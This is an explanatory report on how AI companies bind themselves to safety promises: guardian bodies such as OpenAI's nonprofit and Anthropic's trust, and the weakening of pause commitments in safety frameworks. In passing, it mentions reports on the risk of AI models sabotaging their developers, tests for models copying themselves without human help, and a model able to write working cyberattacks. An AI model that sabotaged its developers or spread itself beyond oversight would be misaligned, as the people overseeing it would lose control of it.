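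Even so, the attorneys general enforced part of a promise, which none of the guardians in the previous section could be relied on to do. After ten months in which the public could argue the question, they made OpenAI keep the nonprofit in control, though they let it drop the profit cap. Their authority comes from charity law, so investors could not buy their consent with shares, and OpenAI could not remove them by amending its charter.

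Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, has tried to enforce the original promise in court. His first lawsuit, in 2024, accused Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a founding agreement. He dropped it that June and filed a similar suit in August. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block OpenAI's restructuring during the case, which was still unresolved when Fried and Reiter wrote in early May 2026. Musk is poorly placed to represent the public, because his own AI company competes with OpenAI and would gain from any ruling that hampered it. But hardly anyone else can sue, and the same attorneys general who approved the deal are mainly responsible for policing charities.

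### Anthropic's trust

OpenAI could not easily drop its guardian because it had started as a charity. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, chose to create one. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, and Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The number began at one out of five and rose to a majority as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company.

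The trust is weaker than OpenAI's Foundation in several ways. It receives advance notice of certain major decisions but cannot veto them, so it must act through the directors it elects. Its purpose also calls for the same three-way balance that the company must strike, so trustees never have to put safety ahead of profit.

Anthropic's trust also had an escape clause that let a large enough majority of stockholders amend it without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised on the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, call this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They say the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment increased, but they do not give the figure.

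Fried and Reiter, who call the same clause a "kill switch", expect it to work mainly as a threat. They think investors would hesitate to dismiss the trustees while humanity was visibly in danger, for fear of public criticism and government intervention, but might do so if the trustees seemed unreasonable. This is plausible, but it assumes people could agree on whether the danger was real. The trustees would be most useful when they saw a danger that investors did not, but then they would look unreasonable.

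Another weakness is that the parties who can enforce the trust are the ones it is supposed to restrain. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. Because the trust is not a charity, it has no counterpart to the officials who stopped OpenAI's first plan.

The trust's majority on the board has at times given it less control than it appeared to. In the spring of 2026 the trust elected four of the seven directors, or 57%. As Fried and Reiter read the charter, some decisions could require 61% of the directors or the consent of one chosen by investors, and the list of those decisions was secret. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a September amendment removed this provision.

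One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. (Fried and Reiter disagree with loops about which seats two of the directors held, but both count three on each side.) Because the trust had not filled the vacancy, and not because anyone had attacked it, its directors could not have outvoted the chief executive and the other shareholder-elected directors for about five months.

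### The founders' share

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and it rearranged its voting rights to prepare for the sale. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board, now through a single Class T share with no claim on profits. A company owned by the seven co-founders receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not elect.

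Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. These shares can never add up to more than 49.9% of the vote, however many Anthropic issues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The public sale went through in November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private sale alongside it.

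This protects Anthropic well against the sort of pressure that Elliott Management put on BP, because an activist fund could buy every Class A share on the market and still lose a vote. But the arrangement doesn't protect the promise if the founders no longer want to keep it.

The founders' financial interest in the outcome will be small relative to their power. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. On Lichtenberg's figures that is around 1.4% of the company, or 10% for all seven together, and they have pledged to give away 80% of it. They would then cast half the votes while owning about 2% of the shares. At November's prices that 2% would be worth some $30 billion, so they would still have reason to care about profit. But they would bear little of the loss if Anthropic gave up revenue for safety, and equally little if it made a bad decision.

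Founder control ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their jointly owned company for 90 days. Four could therefore leave without reducing the voting power held by the rest. The remaining founders decide by majority how to cast the vote, so two of the last three could direct 50.1% of it. If they cannot form a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

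KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board will divide into three groups with overlapping three-year terms after founder control ends. Shareholders would then vote on only about a third of the board at a time, which slows any attempt to take it over. The trust would still elect the majority, and its share has no expiry date.

The trust's power can still be changed. The filing mentions a wish to keep "long-term flexibility if circumstances change", and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

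If Mowshowitz is right, insiders now have the kind of power over the trust that the 2023 design gave to a large majority of stockholders. That may be an improvement, since people who founded or joined a company because of its mission probably care about it more than fund managers do. But employees generally own shares too. In 2023, OpenAI's employees did far more than its investors to make it impossible for the board to hold out. In such a dispute at Anthropic, employees would have a formal vote in addition to being able to threaten to leave.

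The trustees have changed too. The first five included Paul Christiano, who had founded a research centre on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. By October 2026 only one of the five, the health-charity executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still a trustee. The other three trustees were the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and one seat was empty. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance and not for AI safety. A promise like this can change its meaning without an amendment, because the trustees choose their successors, and the successors decide what "the long-term benefit of humanity" requires.

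Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and excuses it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

### Guardians against owners

An owner who never agreed to a guardian has little reason to accept one later. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years after the sale negotiating for more independence. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, because they argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that spring, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The founders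 had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse to sign.

The founders of Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, had better timing. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board, most of whose directors would choose their own successors. The board would protect the company's "social mission" and brand integrity, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. Fried and Reiter regard this as the first case in which self-appointed guardians could override investors.

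For two decades the two sides settled their differences in private. Then in July 2021 the board, under its chair Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their holdings in Unilever, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, which was more than it had before the board intervened.

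Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's by-laws to limit directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned in early 2026 when the owner required them to sign its code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board. The ousted directors went to court to challenge the changes, and the owner may still lose.

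Etsy, an American online marketplace for handmade goods, shows that an outside guardian can do little if its only power is to withdraw a certification. The nonprofit B Lab had certified Etsy as a "B Corp", a company that meets B Lab's social and environmental standards, and Etsy kept the certification when it went public in 2015. In 2017, after poor results, an activist investor with a stake of about 2% called for changes. Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its staff over the following months.

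B Lab's rules also required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation, which at the time needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares. Etsy chose not to try and gave up its certification. B Lab had enforced its rule, but Etsy evidently preferred losing the label to a contested shareholder vote. The investor pressure came in the same year as the lost certification, but B Lab's deadline would have made Etsy choose between converting and losing its certification in any case.

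### Why some of these structures last

Bosch, the German engineering group, has separated share ownership from voting control since the 1960s. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares but no votes. A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest. Most of the profits therefore go to the foundation rather than to the people who control the company, and the foundation has no power to demand a larger payout.

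Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, adopted a similar arrangement in 2022. Its founding family gave all the voting shares to a trust and all the non-voting shares to a nonprofit. People often cite this arrangement as a model, but the family still helps to guide both bodies, so nobody yet knows how the trust will act without them.

Fried and Reiter point out that neither company has outside investors. Nobody therefore stands to make a fortune by getting rid of the guardian. A leading AI company can't do without outside investors for as long as it needs other people's money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

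Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, is a closer comparison because its shares trade publicly. A foundation that chooses its own leaders controls the company and appoints most of its directors. The foundation's objectives are to give the company a stable basis and to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and other scientific and humanitarian causes. It meets the first objective simply by staying in control, and it needs Novo Nordisk's dividends to pay for the rest. Like the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey on behalf of a school, it benefits when other shareholders do.

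In 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its power as guardian to push Novo Nordisk to compete harder. It forced out the company's chair and most of the independent directors, complaining that they had been too slow to react to changes in the American market for obesity drugs.

In the durable cases, the guardian and the people with money at stake seldom want different things, either because their interests coincide or because there are no outside investors. OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust exist for situations in which doing the right thing would cost investors a great deal, so half a century without conflict at Bosch is weak evidence of how they would fare.

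Lasting ownership also does not guarantee lasting good conduct. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to properly supervise engine software that it had supplied to carmakers, which used it to cheat emissions tests. The foundation and the trust had kept the company in the hands its founder wanted, but they had not monitored the software.

### Is a guardian worth having?

The best argument for these structures is that they slow change down and make it public. Without its nonprofit, OpenAI could have removed the limit on returns and rewritten its purpose with a vote of its board and shareholders. Instead, it needed ten months and the consent of two public officials, and gave up part of what it wanted. At Ben & Jerry's, the guardians lasted more than four years after their quarrel with the owner began, and the owner had to use a manoeuvre that a court can examine. Delay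 gives staff, journalists and legislators time to object, and public scrutiny gives a company more to lose by breaking a promise, even if nobody can prevent it from doing so.

The benefit of openness depends on the documents being public, and many of them have not been. Three weeks before Anthropic's filing, loops pointed out that the agreement governing the trust was unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might limit how the trust chose directors. Outsiders could not tell what majority was needed to dissolve the trust, so they could not judge how much the promise was worth. An AI company could easily fix this by publishing the terms.

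Fried and Reiter argue against guardians, mainly because they answer to nobody. Other critics worry that guardians will do too little because they will give way to investors and staff. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much, and do it badly. A mission such as benefiting humanity is so open-ended that no bonus or contract can reward people for serving it well, and directors who choose their own successors can pursue almost any reading of it. Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and Fried and Reiter argue that in both cases the guardians hurt investors and set back their own cause.

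Fried and Reiter discuss only two cases, mostly from the investors' side, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The failures can also be read as a sign that the boards had too little power to win the fights they started. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. The Ben & Jerry's board could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from granting the same rights another way.

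If that is right, a guardian should be more effective with a narrow power over a single act than with a broad power over the whole company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now stop the release of a particular model. Employees are much less likely to resign together over a delayed product than over the loss of a chief executive, and the committee can stop a release without ruining the company. But it might not dare to stop an important one, and nothing in OpenAI's structure penalises its members if they never do.

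A harder objection is that one company's guardian has no authority over its competitors. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush into whatever business a guarded company gives up, so a guardian at only one or two companies would do society little good. They think this alone may deter OpenAI's present directors from holding back a model, since other companies have caught up and OpenAI's engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. Anthropic's trustees would likewise have to weigh a certain loss to their company against a benefit that rivals could cancel within months.

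## What happened to the promises AI companies made?

AI companies themselves wrote the rules under which they are supposed to hold back dangerous models. These rules appear in documents known as safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Several early frameworks contained a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities.

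Since then, the leading companies have weakened these commitments or made them depend on what rivals do, and no company needed an outsider's consent to do so. They have also kept some promises, including a few expensive ones. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was holding back new models, although no rule required it to.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19, 2023, defined a series of "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). Models with more dangerous capabilities required stricter protection against misuse and against theft of their weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment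 of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level.

From the beginning, the policy let Anthropic loosen its promise. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The first version also allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 15, 2024, added that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

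These edits did not remove the pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic changed some of its smaller promises. It had promised to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late and that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that a shorter one led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

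On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the protection against theft that ASL-3 required. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 safeguards.

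### Version 3.0

Anthropic withdrew the unconditional promise on February 24, 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding standards are among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its stated reason was that pausing alone might let the least careful developers set the pace.

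Some firm promises remained. Anthropic promised not to weaken its protections against people with basic scientific training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. For systems able to automate AI research, it promised ambitious security projects and close monitoring of its own development work, but declined to guarantee that the result would be safe.

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. Anthropic described these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it would grade itself, and said it would try not to lower a goal merely because it could not reach it. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining the dangers its models pose and why the benefits justify them.

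Anthropic's chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on a comparison with the risks other companies' models already pose. This gives the trust a veto it did not otherwise have, but only over decisions Anthropic justifies in that way.

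Anthropic also said it would work towards regular outside review of the reports. It made a full review compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives them a nearly complete text and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish criticism but cannot stop a release. GovAI welcomed the roadmap and the reports as gains in transparency but noted that both still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

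An appendix on competitors contains two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though this promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safety measure that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor, but it did not commit to delaying anything in the meantime.

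Together, these conditions leave a large gap, because neither promise to delay applies if even one careless competitor has a highly capable model or will soon have one. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is clear enough, and it warned that it would often lack the information to tell.

Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The trust therefore had a right to be consulted about removing the pause commitment, but it could not veto its removal.

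### Four more revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the changes made each time.

In version 3.1, of April 2, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to improve safety even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic explained that it had always been free to do this and was only stating it more clearly. The addition does not require Anthropic to pause.

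Under version 3.2, of April 29, the trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief it regularly. Version 3.3, of May 26, redefined the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold, which had covered models that could significantly help a capable team, now covers models that could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

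Version 3.4, of July 8, reduced employees' access to complete Risk Reports. In February Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular security clearance, and it had counted on those readers to object if the public version concealed too much. The new version requires Anthropic to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, while other cleared staff see a lightly redacted one. Anthropic said some of the material was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. It also promised to disclose, at a high level, whenever it redacts a public report.

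The definition of a highly capable model, on which both promises to delay depend, changed as well. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualified if AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looked likely to accelerate further.

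Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding condition. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so the speed doubles only if developers achieve about that much in one year. Anthropic added in July that the condition is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays the same because other sources of progress have slowed. The promises to delay would then not take effect unless the models could also replace the research staff.

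### Rival clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The framework rated models from "low" to "critical" in several categories of danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI would release only models that rated "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those at "high" or below. This amounted to a commitment to pause the release or development of any model that remained above the relevant threshold.

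In the second version, of April 15, 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's leadership makes these decisions and can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the staff group that advises on them. A board committee oversees the process.

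Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made a similar change two months earlier. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it said that if a model approached a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready, it would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability without them. In the second version, published on February 4, 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

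Within six months, all three companies had made their safety rules depend partly on their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's clause is the most restrictive because it requires the company to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival whose behaviour triggered the clause. Google DeepMind's clause has no comparable condition.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and 12 other companies also promised to set thresholds for severe risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. They agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was still urging two of them, the Chinese company Z.ai and the French company Mistral, to publish a full framework.

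### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's best-known promise about AI is older than any of these frameworks. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. That June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that listed applications Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google warned at the time that the list might evolve.

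On February 4, 2025, the day Google DeepMind published its revised framework, Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change. The new text commits Google to appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". If Google had started building weapons under the 2018 text, a reader could have recognised the breach. A breach of the new text is harder to recognise because governments and lawyers regularly disagree about whether a particular weapon is consistent with international law.

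OpenAI moved before Google. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms for customers, while still forbidding them to use its models to develop weapons. That November, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and their contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

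### Two attempts to keep score

A list of broken promises can mislead because broken promises attract more attention than kept ones, so researchers have tried to score companies systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) examined pledges that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to protect model weights and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They intended to keep these pledges until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

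Wang and colleagues turned the pledges into 30 indicators and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what outsiders can see. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about its methods scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. The original pledges were also vague, so the researchers had to decide what counted as fulfilling them. Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended. The study stops at the end of 2024, so it misses nearly all the revisions described above.

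The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers a later period, using evidence collected up to June 3. Seven academics and policy specialists graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Each reviewer graded the areas closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

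| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | F |

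The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line, and that some had made pausing conditional on what competitors did. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". The institute advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes. It also urged OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

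The grades cover topics from benchmark results to whistleblower protection, and do not measure how well companies keep their promises. The four companies that weakened their pause pledges still took the top four places. Anthropic had the best grade for safety frameworks four months after dropping its unconditional commitment. A company that never promised to pause has no pledge to withdraw, but it gets a poor grade for lacking a framework.

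The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and can't always tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also has its own position on the matter. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. However, readers can check the finding about pause pledges against the companies' texts, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it.

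### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic kept several of its promises. It had committed to protecting its models to the ASL-3 standard once they became dangerous enough, and in May 2025 it applied that standard to Claude Opus 4 before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by each clearly more capable model that followed. It published the first of these, for Claude Opus 4.6, on February 10, 2026. By April 2 it had also met two of the goals in its new roadmap by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

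These promises were fairly easy to keep, and Anthropic set most of the terms. In September 2026 it made a more intrusive promise to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had begun working with them by the end of November.

Anthropic does not allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Future of Life Institute records that when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use, Anthropic refused and forfeited the contract. This is the clearest case of an AI company giving up money to keep a stated limit.

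The same limits still allow a good deal. Press reports have linked Anthropic's model to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" even though it had apparently kept its promise.

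Companies have sometimes held back a model without having promised to. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a system that could find unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser and write working attacks on them. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a successor with added safeguards. By then Anthropic's policy no longer contained the unconditional commitment to pause.

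### The pause of November 2026

During the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. No company had offered to slow or pause first, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that all these statements depended on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each could verify.

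On November 30 Anthropic took a limited step by itself. Amodei's essay announced two measures that are easy to confuse. Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security work catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would also delay the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists the paused launches separately from the training delay. But the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release pause, while the article itself describes a delay in training.

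*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the essay's explanation of the training delay. Amodei says Anthropic put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision.

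No rule required either measure. Amodei calls the steps in the essay "voluntary and unilateral" and presents them as a first move towards legislation he would like to see, which Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". The July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy would have required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model could already show that it was safe. Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a clear lead unlikely. The pause instead fits the sentence Anthropic added in April to preserve its freedom to stop when it chose.

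In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan also reports that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the news.

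It is uncertain how much the delay will slow Anthropic down, because research continues while pretraining is on hold. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Such forecasts depend on many assumptions about how AI research will speed up, so the estimate is better evidence that the effect is small than of its exact size.

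Lifland expects more from another step in the essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is voluntary, and the company can end it at any time.

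## Would irrevocable promises be desirable if they were possible?

A waiting period that nobody could cancel would be more dependable than Anthropic's voluntary one, but it would bind the company even if waiting turned out to be a mistake. People argued over this trade-off at length when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, including some who had helped design the original promise and others who had relied on it.

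### The case for keeping the freedom to change

Semafor reported that a board member had defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase seems to come from *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which has "binding ourselves to the mast". Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy as an Anthropic employee, and he doesn't mention a board seat in his post. In 2023 he had helped develop the idea of such policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, so he was partly criticising his own work.

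The people who write the first rules for a danger know very little about it. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. By October 2024 it had decided that the abilities it had described did not justify those safeguards, and it made them a prompt for further testing instead. If the first version had been irrevocable, the old trigger would still apply.

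Anthropic had also expected to recognise a dangerous ability when it arrived. It wrote in its explanation of version 3.0 that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that a model would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time. A company that paused in this zone would have little evidence to persuade a government or a rival to join it.

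Karnofsky also thinks the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop development for years, because it understood the required safeguards to include protection against theft by foreign states. The research organisation RAND had described the most demanding level of such security as "currently not possible". Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models fell short of the threshold. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but any company has less reason to look hard for a danger if finding it would force the company to stop work.

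Karnofsky thinks promises worked best when the goal was ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many separate teams to cooperate on filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The goals that replaced the pause commitment are also of this kind. One was to build an internal method of finding holes in those filters that was as effective as everyone in Anthropic's public bug-hunting programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. But Anthropic graded itself, and it had been moderately confident of reaching the goal, so this is weak evidence about promises that would be painful to keep.

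### The case for holding a company to its word

The critics think a promise that lasts only while it is easy to keep is hardly a promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the whole point of commitments is that people can rely on them in unfavourable conditions. Ó hÉigeartaigh also claimed that Anthropic's staff had used the pause commitment to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones.

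There is good evidence that people relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to its commitments. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", but later said he had meant only that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that they would never change. Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded that early statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were and that the policy had played some part in recruitment. But he saw the early policy as an attempt to make regulation more likely.

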